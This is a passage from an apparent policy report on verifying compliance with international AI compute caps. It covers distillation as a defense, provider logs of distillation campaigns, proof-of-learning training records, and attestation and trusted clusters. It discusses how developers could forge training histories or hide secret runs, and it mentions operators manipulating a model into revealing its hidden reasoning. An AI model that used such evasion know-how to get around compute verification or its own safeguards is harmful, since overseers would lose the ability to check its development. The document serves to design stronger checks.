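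A dishonest developer might test positive without planning to. Many developers with large runs train on some text from other companies' models, to improve their own model's style or fill a gap. The test would be positive both for a model that took 4×10^26 FLOP and saw some teacher text, and for one that took 6×10^25 FLOP and got much of its ability from the teacher. Suppose the council considers the two accounts equally likely, and the test is positive for every honest developer and half of the dishonest ones. A positive result then raises the chance that the developer is honest from 50% to 67%. If every dishonest developer made sure to use some teacher text, a positive result would leave the chance at 50%.

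A positive test shows that the student was exposed to the teacher, but the benefit of exposure varies widely. Each student below trained on about 1,000 examples, and Rawat and colleagues' test identified the teacher of every one. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH500 is a harder set.

| Student and teacher | GSM8K, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, taught by Llama 3.3 70B | 67.3% → 68.7% | 32.6% → 34.0% |
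| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by GPT-OSS-120B | 75.8% → 79.9% | 39.8% → 53.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, taught by GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% → 53.4% | 23.6% → 29.4% |

The first student gained almost nothing and the other two gained a lot, but all three were equally identifiable. The researchers left out five students because distillation had not improved them, so their accuracy figures don't cover students that were exposed but didn't benefit, which are the cases a council would worry about.

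A negative result would count against the developer, though several innocent causes are possible. The teacher may have hidden its reasoning from customers. It may also not be a reasoning model, and the study's stricter detection test caught only one student in seven for the one teacher of that kind. Later training can also hide the signal. In one experiment by Chang and colleagues, further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text cut detection from 100% of students to 3%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The tests are therefore more useful for exposing a careless lie than for supporting a true account.

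### Measuring what the teacher added

To show that distillation replaced compute, the developer needs a copy of its model from just before the distillation stage. Experts can run the same benchmarks on this checkpoint and the released model, then use the same curves to estimate compute from each set of scores. Dividing the released model's estimate by the checkpoint's gives the factor by which distillation raised the estimate.

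In the worked example, the released model looks like a 4×10^26 FLOP run. If the earlier checkpoint looks like a 1.5×10^26 run, distillation explains a factor of 2.7. That is more than the 2.2 needed to bring the declared figure inside the analysts' error range, but another factor of 2.5 separates the checkpoint from the declared 6×10^25. If the checkpoint looks like a 3.5×10^26 run, distillation explains a factor of only 1.14, and even the low end of the analysts' range stays above the cap. The detection test would give the same positive result in both cases.

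The ratio has an advantage over either estimate alone because an error that affects both, such as using reference models that are a little too old, largely cancels out. But Epoch AI's curves don't apply to reasoning models, and distillation is a common way of turning an ordinary model into one. If that happened here, the analysts' original estimate was already doubtful, and the experts would do better to estimate compute from the earlier checkpoint alone.

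The number of attempts allowed on each problem can reverse the result. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after distillation. With one attempt at each problem in a competition set, the model solved 4.2% before distillation and 12.0% after. With 1,024 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, it solved 70.0% before and 53.3% after. Distillation made right answers come up more often but did not widen the range of problems the model could solve. A developer would naturally choose one attempt and its accusers 1,024, so the sensible rule is to use as many attempts as the analysts did in the original finding, and to fix the number before anyone sees the scores.

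Experts can then repeat the distillation stage, starting from the earlier checkpoint and using the developer's data and settings. This is much easier than testing a claim about better algorithms, which requires using small runs to predict the results of a run thousands of times larger. The Qwen3 distillation would take less than two hours on 1,000 chips, so even a much larger stage could be repeated at full size. If the repeated run produces about the same gain, the experts have shown that distillation can turn the weaker model into the stronger one with little compute, and they know how much it took.

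They could also run the stage with ordinary reference answers in place of the teacher's text, as Chen and Du did for their independent models. Tang and Yang cite work by Ding and Zhang in which a student matched the reasoning gains of distillation without a teacher, by learning to avoid its own unlikely words. If the control run did as well as the real one, the developer would have been wrong to credit the teacher. But the low-compute stage would still explain the gap, so that mistake would matter less for the cap than it might seem.

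All of this depends on the earlier checkpoint being genuine. A dishonest developer could take a strong model, train it to perform badly, and present it as the "before" version. A small amount of teacher text might then restore the lost ability, which would look like very efficient distillation. Unless the developer published the checkpoint before the dispute, it would need records showing when and how the checkpoint was made.

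Some developers will have no clean version of the model from before distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* recommends introducing synthetic text early, even in the middle of pretraining, and a developer that did so would have mixed the teacher's contribution into the main run. Experts would then have to train small models with and without the teacher's text and extrapolate, as they would for a new algorithm. Busbridge and colleagues found that the advantage of distillation shrinks as the compute budget grows, so small runs would probably overstate how much compute distillation saved, which would favor the developer.

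## Confirming a declared teacher and counting its compute

Somebody has to confirm which model the teacher was before experts can measure what it added to the accused model. Who can confirm this depends on who owns the teacher.

| Declared teacher | What the developer hands over | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own larger model | A hash of the teacher's weights, the teacher's declaration, and a count of the text it generated | The secretariat, if the developer declared the teacher before the dispute |
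| Another company's model, reached through an API | Account names, dates, model versions, invoices and saved transcripts | The company that runs the model, from its logs |
| An open-weight model | The exact version, a hash of the file, the generated text and the settings used | Anyone who downloads the same file |

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing any part of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give the secretariat the hash of a secret model without revealing the weights. If the developer later has to produce the model, the secretariat can check that it is the same file. The hash doesn't show how much compute the model took, or that any student learned from it. A hash computed only after the accusation is much weaker evidence, because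 it shows only that the file hasn't changed since then.

### The developer's own larger model

An internal teacher is the easiest kind to document, but naming one can be a dangerous defense. In the worked example, the accused model performs like one trained with 4×10^26 FLOP, four times the cap. A teacher good enough to pass on that ability would normally have needed about as much compute, so the developer would be clearing the student by admitting that the teacher broke the agreement.

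Several legitimate explanations are possible. The teacher may be older than the agreement. It may have been unusually efficient to train, in which case the developer has to prove the algorithmic explanation instead. Or the developer may have distilled several specialist models into one. Five specialists that took 9×10^25 FLOP each would total 4.5×10^26 FLOP without any single run exceeding the cap, though the total would be much lower if all five were built from the same pretraining run.

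The secretariat should also ask what else the teacher was for. A teacher with only one student never saves compute overall, so a developer with no other use for its teacher either wasted compute or wanted to move it out of the model it planned to release and into one that nobody would see. If the teacher also served customers or taught a family of smaller models, its existence needs no special explanation.

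### Another company's model

A company that sells access to its model keeps records of who sent which requests and when, and the developer that sent the requests cannot alter those records. If the developer's explanation is true, the records could support it, as centrifuge parts from Pakistan supported Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium particles inspectors found had come in on imported equipment.

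So far, providers have used their logs only to accuse other developers of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access to foreign models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic.

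Anthropic tied the traffic to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

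The reaction was skeptical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Critics also pointed to a dispute over its scraping of Reddit. These criticisms have no bearing on whether the 16 million exchanges took place, though the charge of hypocrisy has some force. A more relevant weakness is that Anthropic published its counts and conclusions without the logs. Lichtenberg's article quotes none of the three accused companies. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, when its researchers told the referees of their *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned from copied OpenAI reasoning. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on whatever AI-written text was already on the web.

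Other providers reported similar activity. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs, and Google documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, including one by Alibaba about nine times the size of the original three combined.

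### How much text the exchanges contain

The number of exchanges puts a rough limit on how much teacher text a student could have been trained on. Anthropic did not publish token counts, so the table uses an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and compares the total with a pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

| Company and period | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of 15 trillion |
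|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 3×10^8 | 0.002% |
| Moonshot, reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 6.8×10^9 | 0.05% |
| MiniMax, reported February 2026 | 13 million | 2.6×10^10 | 0.17% |
| All three, reported February 2026 | 16 million | 3.2×10^10 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 2.4×10^10 | 0.16% |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 4.6×10^10 | 0.3% |
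| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 3.0×10^11 | 2% |

The assumption of 2,000 tokens seems to be the right order of magnitude. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests an average in the thousands. Coding sessions can run much longer, but much of a long session is code and files that the customer sent rather than text the teacher wrote.

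If a developer claimed to have distilled throughout pretraining, with the teacher's text replacing much of the ordinary data, and offered logs of this size as evidence, the council could reject the claim without examining the model. The 16 million exchanges would have to average about 94,000 tokens each to make up even a tenth of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set.

The volume of teacher text is much weaker evidence about distillation late in training, where a little text can have a large effect. About 1,000 examples greatly improved some of the students that Rawat and colleagues trained, and 16 million exchanges would supply 16,000 times as many. A teacher can also contribute without writing any text for the student to imitate. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude the source of rewards for reinforcement learning. A grade takes only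 a few tokens, but it can steer a student that has written thousands of tokens. So the table limits how much teacher text the student read, but the teacher could have had a large influence even if its share of the text was tiny.

Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures. Just Security acknowledges that the gain is difficult to measure from the outside. The developer would still have to show the gain by comparing its model before and after distillation.

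A developer that proves its model learned from a declared teacher could still have used hidden compute. In February 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Just Security.

### Matching the logs to the model

A count of logged exchanges can overstate or understate how many the student learned from. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the log count would include them all. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a developer could count a rival's traffic as its own.

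Logs can also fail to identify the student's developer. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from vendors that had recorded ordinary users' conversations with Claude, so Anthropic's logs would show only the users. MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax, and Anthropic believes the service was meant to collect conversations for training.

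The developer can fill these gaps with the transcripts in its training data. It could compute a hash of each transcript, the provider could do the same for each exchange in its logs, and a neutral panel could count the matches. Neither company would have to show the other its full records. They would first have to agree on a format, because a single changed space would prevent a match. The check would fail if the provider had deleted the text, perhaps under its privacy rules, and kept only billing records.

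Matching exchanges should count only if they predate the student's distillation stage, because a developer that had gone over the cap could open accounts after the accusation and create a convincing trail. Accusers can also get dates wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of the mismatch, but a council would have to ask which version was distilled from which teacher.

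### When the witness is a rival

A developer that asks for a provider's logs may have to admit that it broke the provider's terms of use. It could face much more than a contract claim under proposals now circulating in the United States. Just Security argues for putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the list of companies that need a license to receive controlled American goods. If they didn't change their conduct, the government would sanction individual researchers and finally block the companies' assets. Just Security also mentions charges of unauthorized computer access. It says each step depends on the government's ability to build an evidentiary record, and a developer's answer that named the accounts, dates and staff involved would help the government build one.

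This gives an honest developer a reason to hide the true explanation or name a harmless teacher instead of the real one. An agreement could reduce the problem by letting the panel receive the account names in confidence and report only the number of matches and the period they covered. It could also forbid governments from using an answer to a clarification request for any other purpose. A provider that took part in the matching would still learn that one of its customers had been distilling, and could work out which accounts to close.

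The provider is often also a competitor, and its interests can conflict. It might want the accused developer to face an inspection, and so understate how much its model had taught the student. But in February Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' progress depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that observers were therefore wrong to treat that progress as proof that export controls had failed. That argument would help DeepSeek if it ever had to explain a compute gap.

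An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes distillation as "the critical core" of AI development at the companies it accuses. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. If the United States presented a forensic compute finding against one of these companies, the company could cite the advisory in its defense, provided it was willing to accept the accusation of distillation.

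A council should therefore rely on the provider's records and give much less weight to the provider's opinion of how much the exchanges mattered. The records may need interpreting too, because the three agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the text is less useful for training. A provider that followed this advice would have logs of many exchanges from which the student learned little.

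### A model that anyone can download

An open-weight teacher avoids most of these difficulties. Anyone can download the file and compare its hash with the one the developer supplied. The release date is public, and thousands of people may already have copies that the developer can't change. Experts can run the teacher on a sample of the developer's prompts with the same settings and random seeds. If the account is true, they should get nearly the same text, apart from small differences caused by hardware and software.

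No outside usage log exists, however, because the developer ran the teacher on its own chips. The advisory lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI released that model's weights publicly, so its own records would not show how anyone used a downloaded copy. The amount of text has to be worked out from the developer's chip records. A teacher with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4×10^22 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or roughly 42,000 hours on an H100 at 50% utilisation, and utilisation is usually lower than that when generating text. A developer that claims to have produced that much text should have records of the work.

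An open-weight teacher is also a weak explanation if the accused model beats every open-weight model of its time at everything. A developer that had used a rival's closed model would be tempted to name an open one instead, because doing so carries no legal risk. Statistical tests that rank candidate teachers would help, as long as the experts included closed models among the candidates.

### Whether a student inherits its teacher's compute

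The parties may agree on which model was the teacher but disagree about whether its training compute belongs in the student's total. The EU's rules leave it out, and a treaty that copied them would have a loophole. Suppose the developer in the worked example secretly trained a teacher with 4×10^26 FLOP, distilled it into a student with 6×10^25 FLOP, and released and declared only the student. The declared figure would be true and the student would be legal. The analysts would have been wrong about the student but right that the developer had run a training job of the size they estimated.

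Counting the teacher's compute closes the loophole but creates absurd results. If DeepSeek's small R1 models each inherited the full R1's total of roughly 4.1×10^24 FLOP, all of them would exceed a cap of 10^24, however little compute their own training took. Under the worked example's cap of 10^26, a company that had trained a model at exactly the limit could not legally distill it into a cheaper version. A customer who trained a model on text from an API would have to count a compute figure that the provider may never have published. And if the rule covered any AI-written text, a model trained on web text would inherit compute from every model whose output was in that text.

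Adding only the compute that produced the text to the student's total doesn't solve the problem, because that amount is so small. A teacher with a trillion active parameters would need about 6.4×10^22 FLOP to generate all the tokens in the 16 million exchanges, a thousandth of the declared figure in the worked example.

A better rule might exclude the teacher's compute only if the developer names the teacher and the teacher was legal. The secretariat would check the declaration and accompanying hash for an internal model, and the rival's declaration for a rival's model, though a company in a state outside the agreement would not have made one. An undeclared teacher's full compute would count toward the student's total, so hiding the teacher would gain the developer nothing once experts had found it. The exclusion makes sense for legal teachers because the agreement already accepts models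 of their ability, and a student is usually weaker than its teacher.

That rule would still allow a slower kind of evasion. A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, use its output to improve a second run of 10^26, and use the second model to teach a third. Every teacher would be legal, and after four generations the chain would have used 4×10^26 FLOP in total. It is unclear how much ability would build up along such a chain. To address this, a treaty could require developers to declare the whole chain, even if only the last run's compute counted.

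None of the fifteen articles in the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI mentions distillation. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters. That doesn't include generating text from a teacher, so only the student's own run would count toward its compute. Many teachers would be available, because the draft lets people keep using existing models, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 of those had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

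The draft controls distillation mainly by other means. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report all its training data in advance and use only approved methods. The draft counts data generation as a method, so the treaty's technical staff could refuse to approve distillation. Inspectors who read the data should also notice text written by a teacher model. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers don't have to report anything. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, could train once on all the text in the 16 million exchanges using about 7×10^21 FLOP. Another article restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, which might cover a developer that deliberately kept its distillation below them.

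The draft's article on disputes also contains a clarification step, separate from the council's power to request information. A state that receives a concern must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. That is probably enough time to name a teacher and hand over a hash, but hardly enough to get a foreign competitor to search its logs. If the treaty's technical staff did receive any logs, the American and Chinese governments would both get them too, because the draft forbids the staff to withhold anything from either. A provider would have to weigh that before agreeing to help.

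## Training records that can be checked at a distance

A developer that can show how it trained its model does not have to explain why the analysts' estimate is too high. In the worked example, the analysts inferred the figure of 4×10^26 FLOP from the finished model. A record of the training run, from the first random weights to the released ones, would replace that inference with a count of the compute used. It would also settle questions that otherwise depend on the developer's word, such as which optimizer it used or whether its "before distillation" checkpoint is genuine.

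The obvious weakness of training records is that the developer keeps them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Since 2021, researchers have been designing records that outsiders can check by repeating small parts of the training run.

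### What the developer saves and deposits

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning" as a way to settle who owns a model. The model's creator produces intermediate weights that nobody else would have. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the method to check compliance with rules on large training runs, including agreements between rival states. The record he proposes contains the settings and random seed, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints saved during training.

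Fitted to a clarification request, the procedure would run like this:

1. Before training starts, the developer fixes its settings and data and deposits a hash of them with the secretariat.
2. During training it saves checkpoints at regular intervals and deposits their hashes as it goes.
3. If another state accuses it, the developer opens some segments of the record. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighboring checkpoints, and the checker picks the segments at random.
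4. For each one, the checker confirms that the files match the deposited hashes, loads the first checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The developer can deposit a single hash that covers many checkpoints. It hashes each checkpoint, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To reveal one checkpoint later, it hands over the file and a short chain of hashes, about 10 for a record of 1,000 checkpoints. Anyone can use these to recompute the deposited hash, while the other 999 checkpoints stay secret.

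The record also has to begin with random weights. Otherwise, as Shavit points out, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" with the final weights of the one before. He would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known program, so that a checker can regenerate them.

### How many segments to re-run

Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original run. A random sample is enough to catch widespread falsification. If a share f of the segments is false and the checker picks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

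1 − (1 − f)^k

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, derive this formula for scientists who check one another's training runs, and it roughly matched their measurements on small networks. The formula holds only if the developer deposits the hashes before the draw. They suggest basing the draw on a number that does not exist until then, such as the next entry in a public blockchain.

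| False share of the record | Segments needed for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |

The number of segments that must be re-run depends on what share of the record is false, and barely on the record's length. Saving checkpoints more often therefore reduces the compute needed to check the record but increases the storage it requires. Suppose the accused model has a trillion parameters, so that each checkpoint, including the optimizer's working values, takes about 10 terabytes. The next table shows what it would take to re-run 44 segments of the declared 6×10^25 FLOP run.

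| Segments in the record | Storage for all checkpoints | Time to re-run 44 segments on 1,000 H100s at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 petabyte | 618 days |
| 1,000 | 10 petabytes | 62 days |
| 10,000 | 100 petabytes | 6 days |

Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by drawing the segments to check while the run is still under way. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer deposits its hashes, learns which segments were drawn, and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. A developer that kept 459 of 10,000 segments would need about 5 petabytes instead of 100. The number of draws should not be fixed in advance, because after the last one the developer would know that nobody could check the rest of its run. If the developer cannot produce a segment that was drawn, the council should treat the check as failed, because otherwise developers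 could avoid failing by claiming to have lost the files.

### Fakes that a random sample misses

To hide a run of 4×10^26 FLOP behind a record of 6×10^25, the developer would have to leave out 85% of the work. If it spread the omission over the whole record, almost any re-run segment would fail the check. But 44 random checks would miss a falsehood confined to one segment in 1,000 about 96% of the time.

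The remedy is a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose two such tests. One measures how far the weights moved in each segment. When they joined parts of two separate runs into one false record, the join showed up as an abnormally large change. The other uses the fact that a language model briefly does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the text that the developer says came just before it, the checkpoint probably didn't come from that training. Segments that look odd are re-run first.

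Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests would use 1.3% of the original training compute. For the declared run, that is 7.8×10^23 FLOP, or 18 days on 1,000 H100s. The tests also need every checkpoint, so a developer that deletes most of its checkpoints during the run would have to let someone test them before deleting them.

Tests on logged statistics are easier to fool. Nguyen and colleagues also had developers report summary figures about each training step, but none of the detectors they tried could tell honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine figures, and only re-running segments of training caught the fabricated runs.

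Nobody has proved that any of these schemes is secure. Other researchers broke early versions of proof of learning by forging records with less compute than honest training takes, and Choi and colleagues present their own tests as a first proposal. They acknowledge that the tests could miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. That is a serious problem for a ban on certain training data but a much smaller one for a compute cap, because a little extra data takes little extra compute. The bigger worry is that their main experiment trained a 124-million-parameter model on 8.8 billion tokens, a run about nine million times smaller than the declared one. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, up to a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training.

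### Why the date of the deposit matters

The same files would prove much less if the developer produced them after the accusation, because it would already know the final weights and would only have to invent a training history that ends there. Shavit assumes that some forgers, such as states, would spend more compute on a fake than the original run used. A ten-day deadline would not prevent this. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed does 3.4×10^25 FLOP in ten days, more than half the declared run, and the developer may have had months to prepare since releasing the model.

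A developer that deposits a hash before training has to choose its data and settings without knowing where they will lead. Choi and colleagues tighten this by tying the starting weights and the order of the data to the data itself. They calculate the random seed as

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of training data, and r is a random number that the developer picks. Changing a single character of the data changes the seed, and with it every starting weight and the position of every document. A forger therefore can't adjust the data a little to steer a fake run towards weights it already has.

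Hashes that the developer deposits during the run show that the records existed by the date of deposit. A dishonest developer would therefore have to build a false history alongside the real run, before anyone had accused it or chosen a segment to check. It would also have to guess which tests checkers might use later. Shavit notes that checkers can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does with its methods of detecting nuclear activity, and they can apply tests invented after the deposit.

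The deposit costs almost nothing, and a developer that is never accused reveals no secrets. The main expense is storing the record, and an agreement would have to say how long developers must keep it.

Developers already save checkpoints during large runs, so one that made no deposit may still have most of the files. The council should have a sample of the training re-run, since a crude fake would fail. Passing would be stronger evidence if something outside the developer's control, such as a cloud company's backup logs, dated the files.

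### When two chips give different weights

Honestly repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different chips do the additions in different orders. These differences accumulate over thousands of steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that the same run on three types of Nvidia chip gave different weights, even with identical software and random seeds.

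Choi and colleagues deal with this by allowing a tolerance. If a segment starts at weights W₀, the record puts its end at W, and the re-run ends at Ŵ, they calculate

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

The double bars mean distance, so the error is the distance between the two endpoints divided by the distance training moved the weights. If both runs moved the weights by about 10 units and ended 0.2 apart, the error is about 2%. The checker accepts the segment if the error is below a limit based on repeated honest runs. The limit must be loose enough to accept honest training but tight enough to make forgery difficult.

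Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences instead. The developer trains with more precise numbers than the final model needs and rounds the results after each step of the calculation. When a result falls close to a rounding boundary, the developer records which way it was rounded, and the checker copies that choice. The method produced identical weights on all three chip types for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

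Exact replication lets the two sides narrow a dispute to one segment of the training run. If the checker re-runs the training and gets a different final hash, they compare hashes from the halfway point, then from the middle of the part where they disagree, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about 10 comparisons find the first segment where the hashes differ, and a judge has to repeat only that segment. The method slows training because it needs longer, more precise numbers than the ones large developers use for speed. Developers would also have to record the rounding during the original run.

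Liu and Sharma (2026) try to reduce the overhead of recording in *Training Witnesses*. Their system runs a small program next to the training code that fingerprints the weights at every update and writes the fingerprint to a signed log, which nobody can edit without breaking the chain of signatures. It also replays a random sample of updates while training continues. On a 2-billion-parameter run, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At that slowdown, the declared run would take about 20 days on 100,000 H100s instead of about 17. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% far more easily than one of 20%, so this is probably still too slow for routine use. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program on its own machines, which is a strong assumption if a state is helping the developer.

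### Signatures from chips and mathematical proofs

Hardware attestation would let a checker rely on the chip instead of the developer. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of the code it ran and the data it used. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how signed certificates could one day confirm a model's whole history, so a checker would not need to re-run anything.

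However, the party that wants to cheat owns the chips and has them in its own building. According to Srivastava and colleagues, customers lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip. Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such hardware as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after sale, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Ansari judges that attestation still needs research and development before it can be used for treaties. According to the sources he reviewed, Nvidia's version works only on single chips, with wider support promised for a later generation. He argues that an agreement should accept hardware that reveals tampering, which is the standard the IAEA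 works to, instead of waiting for hardware that nobody can tamper with.

A zero-knowledge proof would need no trusted chip. It shows cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result and reveals nothing else about the computation. A developer could in principle use one to prove that it trained its model with 6×10^25 FLOP while keeping the data, weights and methods secret.

In practice, the proofs take far too long to make. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, proving training is much harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer. One of the better systems needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' small language model would take six months. Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added parameters, is faster to prove.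 *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that making a proof takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, and that checking the final proof takes a fraction of a second on a laptop.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proving the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. In their method, the developer instead commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof contains nothing about the training, so the proving time doesn't depend on the length of training, and the proof can't show that a developer stayed under a cap. It could still help with a claim of distillation, because the developer could prove how its earlier checkpoint scored on the council's questions without handing the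 checkpoint over.

For the next few years, then, re-running segments is the realistic option.

### What a genuine record proves

If the record runs unbroken from random weights to the released model, and the tests find nothing wrong, the checker can add up the operations in every segment to get the compute the developer used to update these weights. In the worked example, the total would be 6×10^25 FLOP, and the analysts would have been wrong about the model's own training, whatever the cause of their error.

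The total does not include work that never changed these weights.

| Work outside the total | What the record shows | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | The text the model trained on, but not the samples the developer rejected | The program that generated the text, and job records |
| Training a teacher | The teacher's text, if the developer trained on any | The teacher's own declaration or training record |
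| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | The attempts the model learned from | Counts of all generated tokens |
| Discarded and secret runs | Nothing | Accounting for all the developer's chips |

Whether these gaps matter depends on the agreement's counting rules. Checkers can partly close the synthetic-data gap. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the developer to show where a random sample of its data came from. The developer could point to a position in a public dataset, name the company that supplied the text, or produce the program that generated it. A checker could then run that program and check whether it produces similar text.

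Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own training data, so the developer can't deposit that data in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol for this reason. A checker could still load a recorded checkpoint, regenerate the attempts from the recorded seeds, and repeat the update. But this would not protect against data constructed to produce a desired result, which matters more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the compute.

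The largest weakness of training records is that they can leave out discarded and secret runs. A developer that distilled its released model from a secret, illegal teacher model could present a genuine record of the released model's training run. Nguyen and colleagues state that their method verifies the run a scientist submits, not how the scientist arrived at it. Shavit notes that published records would not prove that a company trained no other models.

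A checker has to examine how the chips were used to rule out a secret run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that each data center keep a register of what its chips did. A checker would re-run some of the entries, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A secret run of 4×10^26 FLOP would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about 117 days, so a developer that could account for all but 50 days of that cluster's year would have shown that the run didn't happen there. A developer with more days missing would have an incentive to exaggerate its declared work to cover them, so Baker and colleagues would also check for duplicated jobs and unnecessary calculations. These checks go well beyond answering a question about one model, and they cover only the chips that the checkers know about.

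### Where the checks could run

Whoever re-runs a segment needs the weights, the data and the code, which a developer doesn't want a rival government to have. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer, which has already deposited hashes of its files, brings the files to the cluster. The checkers confirm that the files match the hashes and run the tests, and only the verdict leaves the building. The 44 segments would take up about half a petabyte, which a courier can carry on disks, and no inspector would have to enter the developer's premises.

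Baker and colleagues divide the work so that each side handles the risk that worries it. The checkers worry that the equipment will give false results, so they supply, secure and operate the chips. The developer worries about theft, so it supervises the operators, controls the room around the cluster, blocks radio and wired communication, and prevents anyone from taking out a disk. It also limits how much information the checkers can take away. They should need only one line to report a verdict and a compute figure, so a longer message would be suspicious.

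*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes a similar facility in a larger scheme. States would install simple verification devices in their data centers and build one data center that all of them had verified, where programs could examine secret material without exposing it. The report concludes that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computing but probably could within a few years with serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

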